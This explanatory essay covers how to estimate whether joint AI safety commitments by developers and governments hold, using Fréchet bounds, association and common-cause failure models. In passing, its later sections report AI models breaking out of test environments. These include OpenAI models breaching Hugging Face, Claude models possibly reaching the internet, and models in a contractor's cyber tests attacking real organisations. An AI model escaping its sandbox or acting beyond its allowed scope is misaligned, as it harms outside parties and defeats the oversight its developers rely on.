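# Estimating whether joint AI commitments hold when the parties depend on one another

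## What AI developers and governments have promised, and what joint success means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments with power over them, have made a growing number of safety promises. Some have promised to install certain safeguards or let outsiders inspect their work, and some have promised to slow down. Many of these promises do little good unless several parties keep them at once. If five companies hold back a dangerous kind of system and a sixth releases one, people are still exposed to the danger. Judging such an arrangement therefore requires estimating how likely it is that all the parties will keep their promises, not just how likely each one is to do so.

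If each of six hypothetical companies looks 90% likely to keep its promise, and one company's conduct has no bearing on another's, the chance that all six will keep their promises is about 53% (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). But AI companies watch each other closely, compete for the same customers and face the same governments. Some have also written into their policies that their duties depend on what their rivals do. The true chance may therefore be higher or lower than 53%, and which it is can't be determined from the six individual estimates alone.

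### Three kinds of promise

A commitment may be unconditional, binding a party whatever happens, or conditional, binding it only if a stated condition holds. The condition may concern the party's own models, as when a company must have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain capability. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. The condition may also concern other parties, as when a company promises to hold back if its competitors do. Only a condition about other parties makes one party's duty depend on what another does. Two companies with identical if-then commitments may reach the triggering capability a year apart, and neither needs to know what the other did.

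Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made promises of all three kinds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023 and centred on an if-then commitment for its first two and a half years. As Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

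According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, Anthropic could always revise the old policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But the pledge itself contained no such condition, so until Anthropic revised it, the duty to pause applied whether or not other developers paused.

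Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It has also adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", which aim to keep it in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Fortune (2026) described the outcome as a commitment to match rivals' safety efforts that leaves Anthropic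 significantly less constrained by its own rules than before. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the same language on competitors.

Two words in that language matter for any estimate, "confident" and "relevant". "Confident" makes the trigger a belief, so Anthropic's restraint can fail to begin because rivals are careless, or merely because Anthropic cannot tell whether they are. The duty is also far easier to trigger if "relevant" covers two American competitors than if it covers every capable laboratory in the world. Membership in a credible industry-wide safety regime also changes how much security the recommendations call for. Developers would defend their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but members would not need to treat one another as threats.

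OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct, but in the opposite direction. The April 2025 update to its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew immediate criticism.

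Anthropic's competitor-contingent duty begins when the other developers behave well. OpenAI's duty applies from the start, but a single careless release by another developer may loosen it, and OpenAI can choose whether to adjust. A forecaster therefore has to ask what would trigger Anthropic's duty and what would weaken OpenAI's.

An estimate that relies on the clause should also give the date of its wording. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An estimate based on the 2025 wording may not hold after the rewrite.

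### Promises that run side by side

Most of the commitments that followed in the autumn of 2026 contain no such condition. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI capabilities. By "pacing" he means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In the first step, every frontier company gives a team of third-party evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to require it of its competitors. The other steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it legally difficult, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei offered both as proposals, so neither is binding yet.

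*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI then made the same commitment on evaluators, and that the laboratories have so far not given the full access they promised. The order of events suggests that OpenAI acted because Anthropic had. But the two promises remain parallel. Anthropic committed itself unilaterally, so it would still owe its evaluators access if OpenAI denied access to its own.

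On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further "voluntary and unilateral" actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes this pledge and finds it hopelessly inadequate. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Some of these promises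 are conditional, but the conditions depend on Anthropic's own judgement, not on what its competitors do.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own statement that day. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes a starting point for safety standards that companies would share. The proposal contains no reciprocal duties, though an agreement on shared standards could one day include them.

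The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is the arrangement closest to the example of six companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. CNA (2026) reported that the signatories met members of the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for some of its terms. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. In CNA's account, the White House statement has no term that makes one company's duty depend on another's, so Google would still have to hire an auditor if Meta did not.

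Agreements between governments offer less to assess. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his second essay, and on a dialogue about AI, which Reuters reported that month. Each works only if both governments are willing to take part. But either government could train a larger model without violating the reporting agreement, so it contains no promise of restraint whose chances of holding could be estimated.

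### Compliance rates, and what one party's conduct reveals about another's

A compliance rate is the probability that one party keeps its commitment, taken by itself, which statisticians call a marginal probability. Each 0.9 in the example is a compliance rate, and it is meaningful only if an observer could tell whether the party had kept its commitment. This is much easier to tell for some commitments than for others. A signatory of the Accord either hires an external auditor by 31 December or does not. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a plan that the company maintains under its current policy, are harder to score because Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress.

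A party that makes an if-then commitment may also be able to redefine the "if". In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it had changed the threshold to the point where either its models could substitute for its entire research staff at competitive cost, or progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly had much to do with automation. A 90% forecast in March that Anthropic would honour its threshold therefore referred to a different event from the same forecast made in August. The July text was the ninth version of the policy in under three years.

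A promise that depends on other parties can go unbroken even if nobody acts on it. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view, in June 2026, that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) treats this as a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In Quartz's account it looks more like a statement of what a slowdown would take than a pledge, but the logical point is sound. If six companies each promise to pause on condition that the other five do, and none of them pauses, no company has broken its promise. An estimate for this kind of commitment should therefore count a party as complying only when it carries out the restraint, and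 should record an unmet condition as a separate outcome.

The links between parties enter through conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For two companies A and B:

P(B complies | A complies) = P(both comply) / P(A complies)

Two parties are independent if learning whether one complied does not change the probability that the other did. The probability that B complies given that A did is then B's overall compliance rate. With six parties the requirement is stricter, because learning how any group of them behaved must not change the odds for the rest.

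"Conditional" has two meanings here. A commitment is conditional if its wording sets a condition. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given some evidence, and it applies to every party, however that party worded its promise. The Accord's six duties concerning auditors run in parallel, but that doesn't make their outcomes independent. News that Google had missed the December deadline would be a reason to revise the estimate for Meta, because the cause might be a shortage of qualified auditors or a White House that has stopped asking, and either could affect Meta too.

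Under its own plans, Anthropic expects to continuously meet the industry-wide recommendation for the risk that AI helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. If it is right, a condition about competitors makes no difference to what the company does about that risk.

### What counts as success

Joint success is the event that enough parties keep their commitments for the agreement to achieve its purpose. A success rule defines "enough": it specifies how many parties must comply, which ones, and for how long.

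How many parties must comply depends on what the agreement is for. One defector may defeat a pause because, as Anthropic said in June in a statement quoted by Quartz, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The natural rule for a pause is therefore that all parties comply. For external audits, five audited companies are safer than none, so a rule of at least five out of six (in general, at least *k* of *n*) may fit the purpose better.

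A count of parties alone can mislead because the parties are not interchangeable. Losing Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, would affect the Accord differently from losing OpenAI. Some of the parties that matter may also be outside the agreement. Amodei estimates in the WPXI story that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and no Chinese developer has signed the Accord. Even if all six signatories kept every term, they would not achieve a purpose that required worldwide restraint.

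Duration is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose that each of six companies breaks an agreement for one month between January and June, each in a different month, and complies for the rest of the year. Whether the agreement succeeded depends entirely on the rule:

| Success rule | Verdict on the same year |
|---|---|
| All six comply on 31 December | Success |
| All six comply throughout the year | Failure |
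| At least five of the six comply at every moment | Success |
| The same five comply throughout the year | Failure |

A compliance rate has to match the rule it is used to assess. A company is probably less likely to keep an auditor all year than to have one in place on 31 December. Unless a forecaster states which of these chances "90%" refers to, the question about the six companies has no definite answer.

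## When compliance rates can be multiplied, and how far off the product can be

The figure of 53% for six companies came from multiplying 0.9 by itself six times. Plain multiplication is a special case of a rule that always holds, the chain rule of probability. For three parties A, B and C:

P(all comply) = P(A complies) × P(B complies | A complies) × P(C complies | A and B comply)

Each additional party adds a factor equal to its chance of complying given that all the parties listed before it complied. The list need not be chronological. Any order gives the same joint probability, though the individual factors may change.

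If the parties are independent, knowing that the earlier ones complied doesn't change the probability that the next one will. Each factor in the chain rule then equals that party's own compliance rate, so the rates can be multiplied. Otherwise, the later factors can differ from the compliance rates, and small differences compound. Suppose each of the six companies still has an overall compliance rate of 0.9, but each company after the first has a 0.95 chance of complying if all the earlier ones have (all numbers here are illustrative). The joint probability is then 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%.

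A forecaster who studies the six companies one at a time learns only the first of those six factors. Six parties that can each comply or breach have 64 possible combinations (2⁶). A complete forecast assigns a probability to each combination, and the six compliance rates alone don't determine most of those probabilities.

### The limits that hold whatever the dependence

The individual compliance rates still limit how high or low the probability of joint compliance can be. Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios for the coming year, and each of the six companies breaches its promise in exactly one of them. If all six breach in the same scenario, they all comply in the other nine, so the probability of joint compliance is 0.9. If each breaches in a different scenario, they all comply in only four, and the probability is 0.4.

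No other pattern gives a figure outside those two. All six cannot comply more often than the least reliable of them does, so joint success is at most the lowest rate. And the chance that at least one party breaches cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of a breach, a total it reaches only if no two breaches ever coincide. Subtracting that sum from one gives the lower limit. For *n* parties with compliance rates p₁ to pₙ:

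max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all comply) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint about chains of AI agents that hand work to one another, points out that each bound is reached under some pattern of dependence. Nobody can narrow the range without information beyond the rates.

| Rate of each of six parties | Product of the rates | Lowest possible joint success | Highest possible joint success |
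|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.70 |

When all six rates are 0.99, the range is five percentage points wide, so a forecaster can multiply them without worrying much about dependence. At 0.9, the range is 50 points wide. At 0.7, the agreement could work anywhere from never to 70% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the lower limit falls to zero once the average rate is at most 1 − 1/n, and they call the limit "right and useless" in such cases. That threshold is about 0.83 for six parties and 0.95 for twenty, so in a large agreement every member can be very reliable and the chance that all of them comply can still be zero.

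One very low rate also confines the probability of joint success to a narrow range. If five companies have rates of 0.99 and the sixth has a rate of 0.3, that probability lies between 0.25 and 0.30, and the forecaster should spend any remaining effort on the sixth company. Individual rates are not enough to estimate joint success in the many cases where no company is nearly certain to comply and none is likely to breach.

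For six parties at 0.9, the product is 13 points above the lower limit of the range and 37 below the upper one, so it can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Multiplication puts the chance of at least one breach at 47%, while the true chance could be anything from 10% to 60%. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, cite a general result that the true chance of at least one breach is never more than about 1.58 times the figure that independence gives (the exact factor is e/(e − 1)). There is no similar cap on how far the independent figure can exceed the true chance, and here it could be almost five times as high.

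Multiplying compliance rates can overstate the risk of a breach by a large factor, but can understate it only by a small one. Even a small factor can matter when rates are low. If each party's compliance rate is 0.7, the product implies an 88% chance of a breach, but the true chance could be 100%. The agreement would then have no chance of holding, rather than about one in eight.

### Positive and negative dependence

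The direction of the dependence determines whether the product is too low or too high. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) calls two events positively dependent if the probability that both happen is at least the product of their separate probabilities, and negatively dependent if it is at most the product. Independent events satisfy both definitions. With positive dependence, one party's compliance raises the probability that the other complies or leaves it unchanged, and with negative dependence it lowers that probability or leaves it unchanged.

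AI companies' compliance could be positively dependent, for instance if one government presses them all to comply, or negatively dependent, for instance if one company's restraint tempts another to race ahead. If two companies each comply with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81, but the probability that both comply can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90. Negative dependence can lower it by at most one percentage point from the product, because two companies that rarely breach would rarely breach together even if they were independent. With six parties at 0.9, the reduction can reach 13 points, as the table shows.

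Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 18,000 software tasks to pairs of AI agents working in sequence. Some pairs ran two copies of one model, and others ran two different models. In the pairs with two copies of one model, both copies failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Each copy succeeded about 61% of the time, so multiplication would predict joint success on 37% of tasks. Their figures imply that both copies succeeded on roughly 59%, so the product was off by more than 20 percentage points with only two parties. The experiment doesn't indicate how strongly companies' conduct is linked.

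Forecasters usually express dependence as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is easy to misread for yes-or-no events. Pohle and colleagues show that the ordinary correlation, called the phi coefficient in this setting, can stay far from 1 or −1 even when the dependence is as strong as the rates allow. In their opening example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The phi coefficient is 0.23, which looks weak, but Cole's coefficient, which compares the dependence with the strongest the rates allow, is 0.83.

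Compliance rates near one can also make strong dependence look negligible. If two companies with compliance rates of 0.9 never breach together, their dependence is as negative as it can be, but their correlation is only −0.11, which a forecaster might well round to zero. If all fifteen pairs among the six companies have that correlation, no two breaches ever coincide, and the probability that all six comply is 0.40, compared with 0.53 from multiplying their rates.

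### Why data on pairs do not settle the answer

It would be convenient if a forecaster could check the companies two at a time, find every pair independent, and then multiply. For three or more parties this can fail. Take three companies that each have a compliance rate of 0.5, in an agreement that needs any two of them. A and B decide independently. C complies only when its own compliance is decisive, that is, when exactly one of the other two complies. Four outcomes are then possible, each with probability 1/4:

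| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | Breaches |
| Complies | Breaches | Complies |
| Breaches | Complies | Complies |
| Breaches | Breaches | Breaches |

Each company complies half the time, and each pair complies together a quarter of the time, as independence requires, so knowing what A did doesn't help an observer predict what C did. But C complies only when exactly one of A and B does, so the three never all comply. If C instead complies when both of the others do or when neither does, the individual and pairwise rates stay the same, but all three comply with probability 1/4. Multiplying the three individual rates gives 1/8 in both cases. Ramachandra and Natarajan trace one of the earliest examples of this kind to the mathematician Bernstein.

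Bhardwaj and colleagues give a formula that locates the problem. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. For two parties, it is the entire error in the product. For three, the error is:

P(all comply) − P(A) P(B) P(C) = Cov(A, B and C both comply) + P(A) × Cov(B, C)

The last term concerns a pair and is zero in the example. The term before it compares A's conduct with the *joint* conduct of B and C, so it cannot be found by studying pairs alone. It equals −1/8 under C's original policy and +1/8 under the opposite policy.

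How much this matters depends heavily on the rates. Suppose a forecaster somehow knew that all fifteen pairs among six companies, each 90% likely to comply, were independent. The formulas that Ramachandra and Natarajan prove exact for this case would then narrow the range for joint success from 0.40 to 0.90 down to 0.45 to 0.55. Joint success is 0.45 if there is a 1% chance that all six breach, a 54% chance that exactly one does and a 45% chance that none does. It is 0.55 if there is a 15% chance that exactly two breach, a 30% chance that exactly one does and a 55% chance that none does.

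The problem is worse when the rates are lower and the pairs are linked. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, compared with 36% if they were independent. The chance that all three succeed can still be anything from 33% to 46.5%. A standard statistical model, which assumes that one hidden factor drives all three, gives 39%. If the true figure is 33%, a forecaster using this model will never discover the mistake by collecting more data on the rates and pairs, and will only become more confident in 39% as the margin of error shrinks.

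Data on larger groups do help. For a chain of four agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues could certify a success rate of at least 25% from data on single agents and pairs, and at least 41% when they added data on groups of three. They could collect such data by running the chain repeatedly, which nobody can do with an agreement among companies.

### When the product is a safe lower limit

A forecaster who cannot measure the dependence may still be able to argue that it runs in one direction. This requires a stronger condition than positive dependence between pairs. In the example above, every pair meets the pairwise condition (independent pairs count as positively dependent), but the probability of joint success is still below the product of the individual compliance rates.

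Esary, Proschan and Walkup gave the condition in *A Multivariate Notion of Association* (1966), a report for Boeing on the reliability of machines, and published it in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). It concerns measures of how well an agreement is going that never fall when one more party complies, such as the number of companies that comply, or whether Google and Meta both do. The parties' conduct is *associated* if every two such measures have a covariance of zero or more, so that no measure tends to go up as another goes down.

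If the parties' conduct is associated, joint success is at least the product of the rates. The proof takes two steps. Let one measure be whether the first party complies, and the other be whether all the rest do. Association then implies:

P(all comply) ≥ P(first complies) × P(all the rest comply)

Applying the same reasoning to the remaining parties, one at a time, leaves only the product on the right. By a parallel argument, the chance that all the parties breach is also at least the product of their separate chances of breaching.

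Nobody could check every pair of measures for six real companies, but Esary and colleagues also proved two facts that make the condition usable. Independent quantities are always associated, and so are quantities that depend only on them and never fall when they rise. A forecaster can therefore list the underlying factors that decide whether each company complies, such as public scrutiny or the state of its finances. If those factors are independent and none of them ever makes one company more likely to comply and another less likely, the product is a lower limit.

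The second requirement is hard to meet. For example, if a team of safety engineers leaves one company for its rival, the move may help the rival comply and cause the company they left to breach. With a factor like that, we can no longer rule out that the product is too high.

Association also shows the direction of the error in the product but not its size. For six companies that each have a compliance rate of 0.9, it raises the lower limit on joint compliance from 0.40 to 0.53, but the true figure could still be anywhere between 0.53 and 0.90. *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014) observes that researchers often tacitly treat the independent figure as a good approximation in such cases, although the inequality only sets a limit on one side.

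The product is an upper limit on joint success under the form of negative dependence defined in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983), which requires measures of compliance for separate groups of parties always to have a covariance of zero or less. One of the paper's applications is drawing from a fixed stock without replacement, and AI agreements can have the same structure. Suppose that six companies have each promised to hire an external auditor, but only five qualified auditors exist, each can take one client, and chance decides which company goes without. Each company has a compliance rate of 5/6, or about 83%, so the product is about 33%, but the true chance that all six comply is zero.

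### Success rules other than "all comply"

Everything so far has assumed that an agreement succeeds only if every party complies. Under a different success rule, the same dependence may have the opposite effect. Suppose the agreement needs only five of the six companies to comply, and each complies with probability 0.9. If they comply independently, the agreement succeeds about 89% of the time. If no two breaches ever coincide, which is the worst pattern when all six must comply, it always succeeds. If all six always breach together, it succeeds 90% of the time. The worst pattern under this rule is for companies to breach in pairs. If A always breaches with B, C with D, and E with F, each pair in a different one of the ten scenarios, the agreement holds in only seven of them.

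The three companies whose pairs are all independent show the same reversal. If C complies only when it is decisive, meaning when exactly one of the others complies, all three never comply together. But at least two comply 75% of the time, compared with 50% if all three were fully independent.

Positive dependence is most harmful when parties serve as backups for one another. Suppose that two companies each promise to warn governments about a dangerous capability that both will discover, and that one warning is enough. If each keeps its promise with probability 0.9 and they are independent, the chance that no warning arrives is 1%. If they always fail together, it is 10%. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise argue that when AI agents check each other's work, multiplying their failure rates overstates the value of a backup that tends to fail when the original does.

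## Shared causes that make parties comply or fail together

A shared cause is an event or pressure that raises or lowers several parties' chances of complying at once. It can lead companies to keep or break their promises together even if they ignore each other. For example, if a credit crunch reduces all six companies' budgets in the same year, several may neglect their safety work, each deciding on its own.

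### A calm year and a stressful year

The simplest model of a shared cause has two possible states of the world, and within each state the parties act independently. Suppose that the coming year will be calm with probability 0.8 and stressful with probability 0.2. Each of the six companies complies with probability 0.98 in a calm year and 0.58 in a stressful one. (All these numbers are illustrative.) A company's compliance rate is its average over the two states:

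0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

A forecaster who studies any one of the companies therefore still arrives at 90%. To find the chance that all six comply, the forecaster should multiply the rates within each state, where independence holds, and only then average:

P(all six comply) = 0.8 × 0.98⁶ + 0.2 × 0.58⁶ ≈ 0.709 + 0.008 ≈ 0.72

Multiplying the overall rates gave 0.53. That calculation averages each company's rate over calm and stressful years before multiplying, as if one company could have a calm year while another had a stressful one.

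The companies here are conditionally independent given the state, so someone who knew whether the year was calm or stressful would learn nothing about company B by watching company A. Without that knowledge, A's behavior is informative because most breaches happen in stressful years. If A breaches, the probability that the year is stressful rises from 0.2 to 0.84, and B's chance of complying falls from 0.90 to 0.64, even though B has not reacted to A and may not even know what A did. Compliance changes the estimates less than a breach does. The six factors in the chain rule are 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97, because each company that complies makes it a little more likely that the year is calm.

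The covariance between any two companies is the probability of a calm year, times the probability of a stressful one, times the square of the gap between the two rates:

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.58)² = 0.0256

Dividing the covariance between two companies' outcomes by 0.9 × 0.1, the variance of a single company's outcome, gives a correlation of about 0.28. That is enough to raise the probability of joint success from 0.53 to 0.72.

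Nearly all of the 0.72 probability of joint success comes from calm years. In a stressful year, the chance that all six companies comply is below 4%, so the agreement is likely to hold only if the year is calm. If the probability of a stressful year rose from 0.2 to 0.3, each company's compliance rate would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86, but joint success would fall from 0.72 to 0.63. Raising each company's compliance rate in a stressful year from 0.58 to 0.70 would increase joint success by less than two percentage points.

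In this model, stress lowers every company's chance of complying, so the companies' conduct is positively associated. The product of their individual compliance rates is therefore still a lower limit on the chance that they all comply.

### Why a more forgiving success rule can reverse the effect

Now suppose the agreement works as long as at least five of the six companies comply. Independent companies would meet this rule with probability 0.89, as before, but companies that share calm and stressful years meet it with probability 0.84. Dependence therefore lowers the chance that the agreement works under this rule, although it raised that chance under the stricter one.

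Dependence does not change the average number of breaches. Six companies that each breach with probability 0.1 commit 0.6 breaches a year on average, whatever the links between them. A shared cause only changes how those breaches fall across years:

| Companies in breach | Independent | Calm or stressful year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Three or more | 0.02 | 0.10 |

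When companies breach independently, often only one breaches in a given year. If all six must comply, that single breach makes the agreement fail that year, so a shared cause can help by concentrating breaches in fewer years. If five are enough, a single breach does no harm, and a shared cause can hurt by making more companies breach in the same year. In the table, the shared cause reduces the share of years with exactly one breach by 23 percentage points. About 18 of those points move to years with no breach, which doesn't help an agreement that needs only five companies, since it would have succeeded anyway. The other 5 move to years with two or more breaches, when the agreement fails.

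### What nuclear engineers do about common causes

Nuclear power stations install duplicate pumps, valves and generators so that one can fail without causing an accident, but a single flood or maintenance error can disable all the duplicates at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and have worked on the problem for decades.

Their simplest way of calculating it is the beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction β of each component's probability of failure to common causes and the rest to causes that affect only that component. *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the engineering-software company PTC, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs.

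To apply the model to the six companies, take β = 0.3. Each company breaches with probability 0.1, so an event with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 makes all six breach together. The rest of the time they act independently, and each must then comply with probability 0.9/0.97, or about 0.928, to keep its overall rate at 0.9. The result lies between the two earlier answers:

P(all six comply) = 0.97 × 0.928⁶ ≈ 0.62

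Plant designers, by contrast, usually care whether all the duplicates will fail. If six pumps each fail with probability 0.1 and are independent, the chance that they all fail is one in a million. With β = 0.3, it is about 3%.

The correlation between any two companies in this version is also about 0.28, the same as in the model with calm and stressful years, but the two models give different chances of success:

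| | Independent | Calm or stressful year | Beta-factor model, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two companies | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All six comply | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| At least five comply | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| At least four comply | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

When only five of the six companies need to comply, a stressful year lowers the chance of success, while the common cause in the beta-factor model raises it. A stressful year typically produces two or three breaches, just enough to break the rule. The common cause produces six, which do no more damage than two under this rule, and concentrating breaches in one year leaves fewer in the others. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a shared cause would make every party breach or only make each one more likely to. Commercial and political pressures on AI companies look more like the second case, since a determined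 company can usually hold out.

Engineers estimate β by counting failures in operating records. If 30 of an operator's 100 recorded pump failures happened in events that disabled a whole group of pumps, β is 0.3. The nuclear industry has pooled such records across many plants. Analysts with enough data can also use the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often an event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group. This model would suit an agreement that can survive one breach but not two. Even with such data, uncertainties can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, according to a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The report includes revised guidance on how to decide which components belong in the same group.

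No comparable record exists for AI agreements. The first deadlines in the White House Accord fall on 31 December 2026, and the same six companies have not been through dozens of similar agreements. The companies are also less alike than six pumps from one factory. Setting β at 0.3 for them would be a guess, as would any probabilities assigned to calm and stressful years.

The engineers' method of grouping components is more useful here than their numbers. The engineers group components by shared features, such as design, maintenance staff, or operating conditions. AI companies share a market and a government, and some also share contractors.

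### Pressures that reach several AI companies at once

Competition is the most familiar of these pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* attributes some of AI's leaps to competition to build ever more powerful models, and lists domestic and global competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A strong release by one company puts pressure on all the others. If that company belongs to the agreement, its release may also be a breach. A release from outside the agreement, say by a Chinese developer, is a simpler case because it puts pressure on all six members at once.

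Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their current lead. If he is right, a Chinese release that erased the lead would weaken the case for restraint at every American company at once. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a rival's release is also a possible reason to adjust safeguards. But both sources describe what a release could do. Neither shows that a particular release made several companies drop a safeguard, so the size of the effect can't be estimated from them.

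Federal policy also affects every American company. In September 2026 President Trump rejected the idea of limits on AI development and said he was more concerned that the United States might lose its lead over China, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By the end of the month, the White House had its own safety accord with six companies. The president could favour voluntary audits while opposing limits on development, so federal policy could raise all six companies' chances of keeping one promise and lower their chances of keeping another.

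Pressure from investors is less evenly spread. In August, Pardesi, Sultan and Dey described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to release more capable systems before their planned stock-market listings. Google, Meta and Nvidia went public long ago and face no such deadline. A company can also remove some of this pressure by delaying its listing. Berkowitz reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI because the company had too much safety work to do.

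A shared cause that affects only two of the six parties has little effect on the chance that all six comply. Suppose that calm and stressful years affect two companies as before, while the other four comply independently, each with probability 0.9. The chance that all six comply is then 0.55, barely above the 0.53 it would be if all six complied independently. A forecaster should therefore check how many parties a shared cause affects before adjusting an estimate for it.

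Public incidents may make companies more careful. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet.

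On September 12, by Berkowitz's account, Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. They had several pressures in common: AI models had breached outside companies, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning, and members of Congress were demanding action less than two months before the midterm elections.

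These events may have moved all four leaders independently. But Amodei published his essay first, and the other three statements endorsed him or the essay, so some of the agreement may come from leaders following one another. The timing alone cannot separate the two explanations. The endorsements also do not amount to compliance. They show that one run of events can raise several companies' stated willingness to slow down, but Berkowitz leaves open whether the companies will follow through.

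### One contractor, four companies

The best-documented shared cause involves Irregular, a security contractor that tests unreleased models for leading AI companies. During its tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. One contractor's problem therefore affected four of the six signatories to the White House Accord.

In a typical test, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave the target in one scenario a fictional company name that happened to match a real domain. The test environment also had unintended internet access. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after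 hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

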